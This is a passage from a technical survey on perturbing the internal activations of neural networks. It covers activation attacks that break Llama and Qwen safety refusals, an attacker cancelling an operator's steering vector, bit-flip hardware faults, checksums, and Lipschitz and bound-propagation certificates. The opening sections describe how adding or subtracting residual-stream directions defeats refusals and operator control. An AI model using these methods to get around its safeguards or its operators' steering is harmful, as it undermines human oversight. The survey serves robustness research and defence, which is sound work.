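| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Chosen with gradients | 100% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Random | 96% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Chosen with gradients | 99% | 82% |

The 96% for Llama is the share of requests for which perturbing at least one of the model's 32 layers produced an unsafe reply. Each request therefore had 32 chances to fail. If every layer failed independently on 10% of requests, 97% of requests would fail at one or more layers. The 41% is the failure rate when an attacker can perturb only the most vulnerable layer. That rate varies more with the random draw. In a repeat with three random seeds, it ranged from 42% to 65%, while the share of requests that failed at one or more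 layers stayed between 92% and 98%.

The judge's verdicts matched human labels on only 79 of 100 sampled replies. Its mistakes could inflate the any-layer figures most, because one wrongly flagged reply is enough to count a request as a failure.

Gu and colleagues call the perturbations minor, which is disputable. They rescale each one so that its entries have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the entries of the activation h. For any vector with d entries,

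‖h‖² = d(μ² + σ²)

so the perturbation is exactly as long as the activation itself. Its relative size is 100%. If μ is close to zero, a random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to h, and adding it turns the activation by about 45° and makes it about 1.4 times as long. In the GPT-2 measurements described earlier, the output changed fastest at about 38–46% of the typical activation length, so a perturbation of 100% would probably go well past the plateau. The size may also help explain why random vectors did so much here and so little in the tests by Ong and colleagues, who kept to strengths that left the text intact.

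If the judge's labels are right, a certificate could show that Llama's refusals survive every perturbation of this size at every layer for at most 4% of the requests. At the worst layer, damaging directions are common enough that a random draw finds one for over 40% of requests. But the results provide little evidence about perturbations of 5% or 10%, where a certificate might still be possible.

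### Counter-steering

Castillo and colleagues tested the reverse situation, in which an operator steers the model and an attacker tries to undo the steering. Their model, Mancelle-3B, learns during pretraining to take the operator's signals through a separate channel that the text cannot overwrite. They compared it with ordinary models steered with a prompt, with light fine-tuning for each concept, or with an added vector.

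The attacker subtracted a direction for the steered concept from the residual stream. The researchers estimated this direction from a difference of averages and from a linear classifier. At the highest strength, twice the typical activation length, every model lost nearly all its fluency, so the researchers measured how much of the concept an attacker could remove while the replies kept at least 80% of their original fluency.

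| Model and steering method | Concept score before the attack (0–2) | Removed using the difference of averages (95% interval) | Removed using the classifier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, separate channel | 1.36 | 39% (17–46%) | 15% (9–21%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, prompt | 1.24 | 11% (4–18%) | 7% (3–14%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuning | 0.95 | 39% (30–60%) | 21% (12–30%) |
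| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, added vector | 0.85 | 65% (53–77%) | 24% (16–33%) |

The added vector did worst because an attacker could cancel it. The operator had computed it as a difference of averages, so an attacker who does the same obtains roughly the same v and can subtract it to undo the steering, since a + αv − αv = a. Subtracting it even made the replies more fluent. No steering of this kind can withstand an attacker who knows v and can write to the same layer.

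The ranking changes when the attacker can only write text. Under an automated search for prompts that undo the steering, Mancelle kept 92% of its concept score, while Qwen steered by a prompt kept only 26%. Mancelle's separate channel protects the operator's signals from the text, but an attacker who writes to the residual stream can bypass it. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks weaken Mancelle's steering about as much as steering added after training. They tried only two directions for each concept and did not search for the most damaging one, so a more thorough attacker could probably weaken the steering further.

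## Hardware faults as perturbations of activations

Hardware faults change activations unintentionally, whereas steering and deliberate attacks add a chosen vector. These faults usually affect only a few activations, but sometimes change them by an enormous amount. Most studies model them as soft errors, which are temporary faults that flip one or more bits without damaging the device. High-energy particles and fluctuations in voltage or temperature can cause soft errors.

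If a bit flip corrupts the result of a calculation, every later layer computes with the wrong number. Suppose entry j of an activation vector should be a_j but comes out as b_j. The fault is then a latent perturbation δ with b_j − a_j in position j and zeros elsewhere. Error-correcting codes can repair many flips in memory, but as *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) points out, they do not cover errors that arise inside the circuits doing the arithmetic. Often the computation finishes normally with a wrong result and nothing warns the operator, which engineers call silent data corruption.

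### What one flipped bit does to a number

Many language models run in bfloat16, a format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. An ordinary number in this format has the value

(−1)^sign × (1 + fraction/128) × 2^(exponent − 127)

For 0.5, the fraction is 0 and the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top fraction bit adds 64 to the fraction and gives 1.5 × 2⁻¹ = 0.75. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent and gives 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

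The damage also depends on the original number. The same exponent flip turns 1 into infinity and 1.5 into NaN ("not a number"). It turns 2 into 0, because the top exponent bit of 2 is already 1. In float16, which has five exponent bits, 0.5 becomes 32,768.

A small ball around h(x) describes such errors badly. A ball of radius 1 includes the change from 0.5 to 0.75 but not the change to 2^127. A ball that included both would need a radius of about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and a certificate for it would have to cover practically any activations the model could ever have. Yet the fault altered only one entry. It is better to limit the number of wrong entries and the size of each error separately:

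at most f entries of δ are nonzero, and |δ_j| ≤ C for every j

With f = 1 and C = 10, all these perturbations fit in a Euclidean ball of radius 10. That ball also contains perturbations that change 4,096 entries by 0.15 each, which one faulty entry cannot do. A certificate for the ball would be valid but harder to obtain than necessary, because it would also cover many perturbations that the fault cannot cause.

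### Bounds on how many neurons can fail

*When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) derives bounds of this kind for plain feedforward networks, in which each neuron applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. It considers crashed neurons, which output 0, and Byzantine neurons, which can output anything.

In a network with one layer, the output is Σ wᵢyᵢ, where yᵢ is the output of neuron i and wᵢ is its outgoing weight. Suppose every yᵢ lies between 0 and 1. If f neurons crash, their terms disappear from the sum, so the output changes by at most f × w_max, where w_max is the largest absolute weight. If no weight exceeds 0.02 in absolute value, three crashed neurons shift the output by at most 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. The shift is exactly 0.06 if all three neurons had weights of 0.02 and outputs of 1 before they crashed. If an application can tolerate an error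 of 0.1 and the intact network is never off by more than 0.04, the network can lose any three neurons and stay within that tolerance.

No network can tolerate even one Byzantine neuron if that neuron's output has no limit. With a weight of 0.02, an activation of 1.7 × 10³⁸ shifts the network's output by 3.4 × 10³⁶. A guarantee therefore needs a limit, C. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui define C as the largest value a faulty neuron can send, but the derivation needs the largest change from the correct value. The change can be larger than the value sent. For example, a neuron that outputs −1 instead of 1 changes by 2. From here on, C means the largest change.

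In a deeper network, suppose f neurons in one layer are each wrong by at most C, and the weights into the next layer are at most w. Each sum in the next layer is then wrong by at most f × w × C. The neuron's function has a Lipschitz constant K, so its output is wrong by at most K × f × w × C. All N neurons in that layer may be wrong by this much, and each further layer multiplies the error by up to another N × w × K. Adding the contributions from every layer gives what El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call the forward error propagation:

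E = C · Σₗ fₗ · K^(L−l) · w^(L+1) · ∏ (Nₘ − fₘ) w^(m)

Here L is the number of layers, and layer l has Nₗ neurons, of which fₗ are faulty. The largest weight into layer m is w^(m), where layer L + 1 is the output, and the product runs over layers m from l + 1 to L. The network tolerates the faults if E is smaller than the error the application allows minus the error of the intact network.

This bound becomes very loose as networks get deeper, because it treats every weight as if it were the largest and every error as if it pushed the output the same way. With 4,096 neurons per layer, a largest weight of 0.02 and K = 1, each layer multiplies the possible error by about 82, so the factor after ten layers is about 10¹⁹.

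A later paper keeps each weight in its place. For functions with K = 1, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, prove a bound for errors in the input, and the same argument works from any layer l:

|Δ| ≤ |W_L| · … · |Wₗ₊₁| · |δ|

The matrix |W| holds the absolute values of the weights in W, and Δ is the error in the output. Suppose a faulty neuron feeds two others with weights 1 and 0.1, and these feed the output with weights 0.1 and 1. An error of 1 then shifts the output by at most 1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, while the forward error propagation is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. But the product of absolute values also ignores cancellation. If the first two weights are 1 and 1 and the next two are 1 and −1, the bound is 2 even when the two errors cancel exactly. Neither formula applies directly to transformers, whose attention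 and normalization steps need their own Lipschitz bounds.

### Random failures

Testing every combination of failures is infeasible. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, give the example of a satellite chip with 150 neurons that may lose 50 of them to radiation. An engineer would have to test about 2 × 10⁴⁰ damaged networks, each on every possible input.

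The 2019 paper assumes instead that each neuron crashes independently with a small probability p. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate the mean and variance of the resulting error, which takes about as long as running the network once. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance of a large error:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ variance / (ε − mean)²

Suppose the output is the average of 1,000 neurons that all output 1, and each neuron independently fails and outputs 0 with probability p = 0.001. The expected drop in the output is 0.001, with a variance of about 0.000001, so the chance of a drop of 0.101 or more is at most 1 in 10,000. If the whole output came from one neuron, it would drop to 0 with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Spreading a computation evenly over many neurons therefore makes large errors less likely, which a worst-case bound can miss.

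This guarantee can be loose too, because Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution and so often greatly overstates the risk. In the example, at least 101 of the 1,000 neurons would have to crash, which is far less likely than 1 in 10,000. The estimates of the mean and variance also require a smooth network in which neighbouring neurons compute similar things, and they can fail for the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They cover only neurons that fall silent, so they don't apply when a fault makes an activation jump to 10³⁸.

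### Fault injection in language models

For language models, most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers flip bits on purpose. Researchers have to distinguish flips in activations from flips in stored weights. If the weight from entry k to entry j changes by ΔW, entry j of the layer's output is wrong by ΔW × a_k, where a_k is the activation the weight multiplies. The size of this error depends on the input. Unlike a flip in an activation, which happens once, the error recurs at every token until someone reloads the weights.

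Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested both kinds in three models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 tasks, flipping one random bit per run. The fault occurred while the model processed the prompt, while it generated the first token, or later. The table shows the models' average accuracy on yes/no questions (BoolQ) and programming problems (HumanEval).

| Task | When the bit flipped | No fault | Flip in an activation | Flip in a weight |
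|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Reading the prompt | 83.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| BoolQ | First token | 83.7% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| BoolQ | Later token | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| HumanEval | Reading the prompt | 42.4% | 40.2% | 38.2% |
| HumanEval | First token | 42.4% | 38.5% | 37.4% |
| HumanEval | Later token | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.9% |

In BoolQ, the first token determines the answer, so a later fault does not change it. Weight faults did more damage than activation faults on programming tasks, where the model generates many tokens and a corrupted weight affects all of them.

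These averages are mild because most bits matter little. Flipping the top exponent bit of an activation in Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini cut accuracy on BoolQ from 84% to 63%, but accuracy stayed above 80% for every other bit tested. Models recovered best with quantized integers, followed by float16, float32 and finally bfloat16. Much of this order comes from how the formats represent numbers, since an 8-bit integer always stays between −128 and 127.

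In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults at a lower level, into the registers that hold numbers during individual GPU instructions. They tested six models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters. One fault caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. Many of the crashes came from corrupted memory addresses. A certificate for activations would not cover these crashes, because the model never finishes computing.

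Silent changes in the output usually came from large numerical errors. In one case, a bit flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flips in the top exponent bit silently changed the output in up to 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for the lowest bits.

### Which parts of the model matter most

The studies disagree about which layers are most fragile. Huang and colleagues found that faults did the most damage in the last three or four layers, where little computation remains to correct an error, but the difference was small. On one science test, Phi scored 80.2–80.4% with faults in its last three layers and 81.3–82.2% with faults in earlier ones. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, found earlier layers more vulnerable in OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. Chai and colleagues found fragile layers scattered through GPT-2 large, while in Llama-3.2-3B the first layer stood out as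 fragile.

The experiments differ enough to explain this. Huang and colleagues flipped one bit at the first token, whereas Xie and colleagues flipped high bits throughout a layer while the model read its prompt. An operator therefore can't assume that layers that were fragile in one study will also be fragile under another kind of fault.

The two teams agree more about the parts within a layer. Both found that errors did the most harm in the matrix multiplication that ends the feedforward part and writes its result to the residual stream. Xie and colleagues found the same for the multiplication that ends the attention part. They attribute this to the normalization step that follows, which rescales the whole vector using statistics of all its entries.

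Normalization can limit the size of an error caused by a hardware fault while nearly erasing the rest of the vector. For example, many models divide a vector by its root mean square. If the vector has 4,096 entries, all equal to 1, and a fault changes one of them to 32,768, the root mean square rises from 1 to 512. After normalization, the faulty entry is 64 and the others are about 0.002 instead of 1.

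### How errors spread during generation

An activation fault can affect later tokens in two ways. It can change the token the model generates, which every later step then uses as input. It can also corrupt the model's cache, where attention stores numbers computed from earlier tokens. Xie and colleagues found that faults did more harm while the model processed the prompt than while it generated the reply, and they attribute this to the cache, most of which comes from the prompt.

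Huang and colleagues also examined how the timing of a fault affects a long answer. In one maths problem, they injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. At most steps the model still almost always reached the right answer, but at two steps accuracy fell by up to 10%. The researchers suspect that those two steps produce tokens the rest of the reasoning relies on, such as a number used in a calculation. Flips placed directly in the cache usually did little damage, but the effect varied sharply between neighbouring layers. Phi's accuracy on the science test was 82.5% with faults in layer 8's cache and 73.3% with faults in layer 9's.

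Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, studied only stored weights, flipping each bit with a fixed probability. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has 128 billion bits, so about one bit flips at a rate of 10⁻¹¹ and about 128 flip at 10⁻⁹. They cite rates of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for protected data-centre memory and 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for systems exposed to radiation.

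At low fault rates, most of the corrupted answers were fluent but had flawed reasoning. In programming tasks, all corrupted answers at rates above 10⁻⁹ were strings of meaningless tokens. Rare faults may therefore be harder for a user to notice than frequent ones.

### Range clipping

Clipping replaces any activation outside a chosen range with the nearest value inside it. If both the correct activation and the clipped one lie between m and M, they can differ by at most M − m. Clipping therefore supplies the limit C that the fault-tolerance bounds need. In the one-layer example, with activations clipped to the range from 0 to 1, three Byzantine neurons can shift the output by at most 0.06, the same limit as for three crashed ones.

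This proof holds only if the correct activation lies in the range. Operators usually choose the range from sample data, so an unusual input may produce a correct activation outside it, which clipping would alter. Clipping also does not correct errors within the range, such as a change from 0.5 to 0.75, and it needs a separate rule for NaN. It adds little computation, because it only compares each activation with two limits and does not repeat any of the model's computation. *FT-Transformer* (2025) combines a selective form of clipping with checksums, which can detect some of the errors that clipping misses.

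### Checksums

A checksum tests a matrix multiplication Y = AW by computing the column sums of Y in two ways. Take

A = [1 2; 3 4], W = [5 6; 7 8], Y = [19 22; 43 50]

where semicolons separate the rows. The column sums of A are 4 and 6, and multiplying them by W gives 62 and 72. The column sums of Y are also 62 and 72. If a fault changes the 22 to 30, the second column of Y adds up to 80 and the check fails.

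In exact arithmetic, this check catches every error confined to a single entry of Y. It misses errors that cancel, such as +8 and −8 in the same column. It also misses errors already present in A or W, because both calculations use the same wrong numbers. To detect a bit flip in a stored weight, the operator can instead compare row sums, using sums of W computed before the fault.

Processors round their results, so the two sums differ slightly even without a fault, and the check needs a tolerance. If rounding never makes the sums differ by more than τ, a single error of size e makes them differ by at least e − τ. A check with tolerance τ therefore catches any single error larger than 2τ. Smaller errors can go undetected, but a certificate for small latent perturbations might cover them.

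The tolerance can be too large to be useful. The test in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) flags an error when the difference exceeds k × u × ‖A‖ × ‖W‖, where k is the number of products in each sum and u is the rounding unit. For k = 4,096, k × u is about 0.0002 in float32 but 16 in bfloat16. A correct checksum can never exceed ‖A‖ × ‖W‖, so a tolerance 16 times that size would let almost any error through. The paper says this test cannot be used with bfloat16. *Calibrating the Checksum* uses experiments to look for a workable bfloat16 tolerance.

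The cost depends on how much of the model the operator checks:

- *FT-Transformer* reports that checksums for attention added 10.5% to the running time on average in a test with 16,000 tokens.
- Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, cover a whole attention calculation with one check. In a specialized chip, it needs 5.3% more area and less than 1.9% more energy.
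- Huang and colleagues checked only the most fragile multiplications, about 31% of the total work. This prevented 80–90% of the accuracy loss.
- Xie and colleagues ignore errors that their experiments suggest are harmless, which saves unnecessary recomputation. Their circuit adds 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power use.

Selective methods add less overhead because they give up part of the guarantee. Huang and colleagues leave most multiplications unchecked. Xie and colleagues base their limits on measured performance, so an error their method ignores could still change the network's answer on an untested input.

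### Formal verification against bit flips

In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that a network keeps a required property when an attacker flips up to four bits in any one stored parameter. Quantization makes the proof easier because it limits how much a flip can change a parameter. For example, flipping the top bit of an 8-bit integer turns 85 into −43.

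BFAVerifier replaces a parameter with a range containing every value the bit flips being checked could produce, then computes bounds on the network's output. If the property holds throughout those bounds, all the flips are safe. Otherwise, the tool describes the problem exactly, as linear constraints, some with whole-number variables, and a solver searches for a harmful flip. If the solver finishes without finding one, no harmful flip exists.

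On small networks that recognize handwritten digits, BFAVerifier settled all 2,160 cases. On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, it settled 147 of 165 cases within an hour each, proving 14 safe and finding a bit flip that broke the property in the other 133. On a digit network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, 54 of the 360 cases ran out of time. The largest network in the experiments had 5,120 hidden neurons, far fewer than a language model has. BFAVerifier assumes that the arithmetic is correct, so its proofs do not cover bit flips in activations.

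## Certificates from bounding each layer

The fault-tolerance bounds multiply weights from layer to layer to find the most error that a few wrong neurons can cause. A similar multiplication can certify a ball around h(x), where every activation may be slightly wrong.

Let g compute one score for each possible answer, and let the model choose the answer with the highest score. The margin m is the gap between that score and the runner-up's. If g has Lipschitz constant L, then

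‖g(h(x) + δ) − g(h(x))‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

When the scores change by a vector of length r, the margin shrinks by at most √2 · r. The worst change lowers the winning score by r/√2 and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. A perturbation δ therefore shrinks the margin by at most √2 · L‖δ‖, and the answer can't change if

‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · L)

Brau and colleagues state this theorem for perturbed inputs, but the derivation works from any layer. In the toy case with activations (3, 1), the scores are the activations themselves, so L = 1 and m = 2. The certified radius is 2/√2, or about 1.41, which equals the distance to (2, 2), the nearest point where the scores tie.

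A large margin gives little robustness unless L is small. Brau and colleagues compared two image classifiers on the same picture. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

### Multiplying through the layers

Combining the constants of the parts gives L for many layers. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove two rules for doing this in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. If one function feeds another, the constant of the combined function is at most the product of their constants. If a network adds the outputs of two functions, the constant of the result is at most the sum of their constants. A weight matrix's constant is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.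 The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1.

A residual layer adds its update to the vector it received, so its constant is at most 1 plus the constant of the update. Suppose every update has a constant of 0.5. Each layer then stretches distances by at most 1.5, and a margin of 4 gives these radii:

| Layers left after the cut | Bound on L | Certified radius |
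|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.26 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 657 | 0.0043 |
| 32 | 431,000 | 0.0000066 |

Later layers are much easier to certify, but a certificate there covers less of the model. With 8 of 32 layers left, it covers a perturbation of up to 0.11 added at that point. If an error enters 24 layers earlier, the certificate applies only if the error is no longer than 0.11 when it reaches that point. Guaranteeing this requires dividing 0.11 by 1.5²⁴, which brings the radius back to 0.0000066. A fair comparison between layers would also use relative radii instead of absolute ones.

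Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly overstate the constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together return the original vector, so their combined constant is 1. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) points out that finding a network's exact constant is NP-hard. In practice, researchers therefore use upper bounds.

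Underestimating L makes the certificate false, while overestimating it only makes the certificate weaker. The power method, the usual way to estimate a matrix's largest singular value, approaches that value from below, so stopping it early gives too small an L and too large a radius. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable errors in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier certified a model as robust on 98.42% of handwritten-digit test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

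### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

The product rule needs a finite constant for every layer, but the standard attention step in a transformer has none. Attention scores pairs of tokens with a dot product, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns, for each token, a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. Both sides of the dot product depend on the activations, so a small change in one token can alter the weights more when the other tokens' activations are larger.

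Suppose each activation is a single number and every learned matrix equals 1. A token with value t attends to two others with values c and −c. The output is

c · (e^(ct) − e^(−ct)) / (e^(ct) + e^(−ct)) = c · tanh(ct)

At t = 0, the two values cancel and the output is 0. If c = 10, moving t to 0.1 changes the output by 7.6, which is 76 times the change in t. If c = 100, moving t to 0.01 changes the output by 76, which is 7,600 times the change in t. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no finite L works for all activations.

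Attention has a finite constant if the activations have a limited range. A certificate at h(x) needs only a constant that holds within the budget, so the lack of a global constant does not rule one out, but someone must first prove a limit on the activations. Transformers usually normalize activations before attention, which limits their size. However, standard layer normalization divides by the spread of a token's entries, and Brau and colleagues note that its stretching factor grows without limit as that spread approaches zero.

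Several replacements for attention have a finite Lipschitz constant. One scores tokens by the negative squared distance between them instead of a dot product, but its bound grows with the length of the text. The LipsFormer architecture uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It also replaces layer normalization with a step that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

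Furuya and colleagues subtract a small multiple η of the attention output from the token's own vector. In the example, this gives t − η · c · tanh(ct), whose slope lies between 1 − ηc² and 1. If η is at most 2/c², the slope stays between −1 and 1, so the layer never increases the distance between two inputs. For c = 10, η can be at most 0.02.

This constant of 1 applies when one token changes and the tokens it attends to stay fixed. If those tokens change too, the layer still has a finite constant, but its size depends on the range of the activations. This weaker bound would apply to steering that adds a vector at every token. Furuya and colleagues also proved that models built from such layers can approximate any function that satisfies the same Lipschitz limits on a bounded region. Their theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

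### Training a transformer under a Lipschitz bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tested how much accuracy a transformer loses when its Lipschitz bound has to stay small. They removed layer normalization and capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They also changed the residual connection from x + update(x) to

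(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · update(x)

where N is the number of residual connections. This weighted average has a constant of at most 1 if the update does, whereas ordinary addition could double the constant each time. In attention, they divided the dot products by the dimension d instead of the usual √d. Attention then has a constant of at most 1, provided that the root mean square of each incoming vector is at most 1. They measured a perturbation by its largest root mean square at any one token, so their bounds don't translate directly into Euclidean radii.

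On a small scale this worked well. A transformer with about two million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted the next character of Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. With 145 million parameters and ordinary internet text, the cost was much higher:

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
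| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model matched the ordinary one only after training on four times as much text. For a margin of 4, a bound of 10²⁶⁴ would give a radius of roughly 10⁻²⁶⁴. The smallest positive float32 number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the certificate would cover no perturbation that float32 can represent.

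The bound grows quickly because it compounds worst cases. With a cap of 16, a feedforward block can multiply the size of its input by up to 16 × 16 / 1.1289, or about 227, where 1.1289 comes from a rescaled activation function. Even after the weighted average with N = 24, the residual stream can grow about tenfold at that connection. Attention's constant depends on the product of two activation sizes, so the huge activations that the calculation allows in later layers make it allow even more stretching.

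When the model ran on a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation entry was only 160. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ can hold whether a model stretches distances a millionfold or barely stretches them. The small activations are weak evidence of robustness, however, because Newhouse and colleagues measured them on ordinary text, without perturbing the activations.

For much smaller networks, the researchers did find that a lower bound went along with greater measured robustness. They compared two simple image classifiers, both about 45% accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound stayed more accurate as attacks on the images grew stronger. They also report that their approximate method of capping weights let norms exceed the intended maximum by around 10%. A certificate for such a model would need to use the actual norms, because small excesses multiply through the layers.

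In their October 2026 review, Brau and colleagues write that they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They think Lipschitz-constrained transformers are better suited to stable training than to certification.

### Following a box of activations through the layers

A global Lipschitz constant has to hold for all activations, including those far from h(x). Bound propagation instead starts from a region around h(x) and bounds the values each later neuron can take for activations in that region.

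Take a back part with two ReLU neurons. The activations at the cut are h(x) = (1, 2), and each may change by up to 1, so a₁ lies between 0 and 2 and a₂ between 1 and 3. The neurons compute

r₁ = max(0, a₁ + a₂) and r₂ = max(0, a₁ − a₂)

and the output is s = r₁ − r₂. Suppose the model keeps its answer as long as s stays above 0.25. Without a perturbation, r₁ = 3 and r₂ = 0, so s = 3.

Interval propagation records only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity:

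1. The sum a₁ + a₂ lies between 1 and 5, and the difference a₁ − a₂ lies between −3 and 1.
2. After the ReLU, r₁ lies between 1 and 5, and r₂ lies between 0 and 1.
3. The lowest possible s is therefore 1 − 1 = 0.

The proof fails because 0 is below 0.25. The bound is this low because intervals do not record which values can occur together. In the box, r₁ equals 1 only at (0, 1) and r₂ equals 1 only at (2, 1), so they are never both 1 and s is never 0.

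Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the activations. Because a₁ + a₂ is always positive in the box, r₁ = a₁ + a₂ exactly. The second neuron is harder because a₁ − a₂ can have either sign, so the ReLU has a bend inside the range. The method replaces this ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. The line through its values at −3 and 1 gives

r₂ ≤ (a₁ − a₂ + 3) / 4

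and substituting this into s gives

s ≥ a₁ + a₂ − (a₁ − a₂ + 3) / 4 = 0.75a₁ + 1.25a₂ − 0.75

The right-hand side is smallest at (0, 1), where it equals 0.5. That is above 0.25, so the answer cannot change anywhere in the box.

The true minimum of s is 1, also at (0, 1). There a₁ − a₂ is −1, so the true r₂ is 0, but the upper limit given by the line is 0.5. This difference accounts for the entire gap between the bound and the true minimum. For a neuron whose input ranges from l to u with zero in between, the largest gap between the line and the ReLU is −l · u / (u − l), which grows as the range widens. If the input can't change sign, the gap is zero. If only a linear output layer follows the cut, there are no ReLUs to replace and the bound is exact.

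A Lipschitz bound fails in this example. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives L = 2 for s, and the corners of the box are √2 away from h(x), so the bound proves only that s is at least 3 − 2√2 ≈ 0.17.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this idea into a method called CROWN for networks with many layers. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each layer's activation functions with lines until the output has a linear lower bound w · a + c, where a is the starting vector. If a can move by at most ε from h(x), the lowest value of this expression is

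w · h(x) + c − ε‖w‖\*

For a box, ‖w‖\* is the sum of the absolute values in w, and for a Euclidean ball it is the length of w. In the example, this gives 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 for the box and 2.5 − 1.46 = 1.04 for a ball of radius 1. To find a certified radius, CROWN repeats the calculation for different values of ε and keeps the largest value for which the proof succeeds.

When a ReLU raises the output, the proof needs a line below the ReLU. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, and CROWN uses whichever of 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the line and the ReLU. On the larger networks tested, choosing the slope separately for each neuron gave certified radii 19–26% larger than those from an earlier method with fixed slopes.

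CROWN certified networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The experiments perturbed images, but the method requires only a region of possible starting values, so it can begin at an inner layer. As with Lipschitz bounds, the bounds loosen with depth. On handwritten digits, the average certified Euclidean radius was 0.51 for a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.23 for one with four. Some of that difference may reflect actual robustness rather than looser bounds, since the networks were trained separately.

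A verifier can remove the looseness by splitting the problem into cases. In the example, if a₁ − a₂ is negative, then r₂ = 0 and s = a₁ + a₂, which is at least 1. Otherwise, s = 2a₂, which is at least 2. Together, the cases prove the true minimum of 1. But each neuron that can switch on or off may double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could require 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. Modern verifiers combine linear bounds with case splitting and split only where the bounds are too loose.

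### Circuits that withstand a range of replacement activations

A modern verifier of this kind can also prove claims about which parts of a network matter. Interpretability researchers look for circuits, small sets of components that they believe produce a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, they usually replace the activations of all other components, often with zeros or average values, and check whether the output stays about the same. This procedure, called patching, is a latent perturbation confined to the components outside the circuit, and each test covers only the replacement values it uses.

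Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a circuit to withstand a continuous range of replacements. They call a circuit patching-robust at an input x if

|f_C(x with the other activations set to α) − f(x)| ≤ τ

for every α that the full network can produce on some input z in a chosen region. Here f_C is the network with only the circuit C responding to x, and τ is the largest acceptable change in the output. In the classification experiments, the output is the score of the correct class.

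To check this, they join two copies of the network. The first copy runs on z, which can be any input within a small range around x. The second copy runs on x, but every component outside the circuit takes its activation from the first copy. The verifier tries to prove that the second copy's output stays within τ of f(x) for all allowed z. The replacement activations all come from the same z, so the definition includes only combinations that the network can produce.

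The search for small circuits starts with the whole network and goes through its components from the last layers to the first. It removes a component if the verifier can prove that the rest is still patching-robust. These circuits were compared with ones found by patching with zeros or averages, and the verifier checked those over the same range.

| Task | Components in the network | Average size of certified circuits | Zero-patched circuits that passed | Average-patched circuits that passed | Average time to find a certified circuit |
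|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 17.0 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 34.3 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 48 minutes |
| Everyday objects and animals | 72 filters | 65.6 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 90 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 5.4 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 3 minutes |

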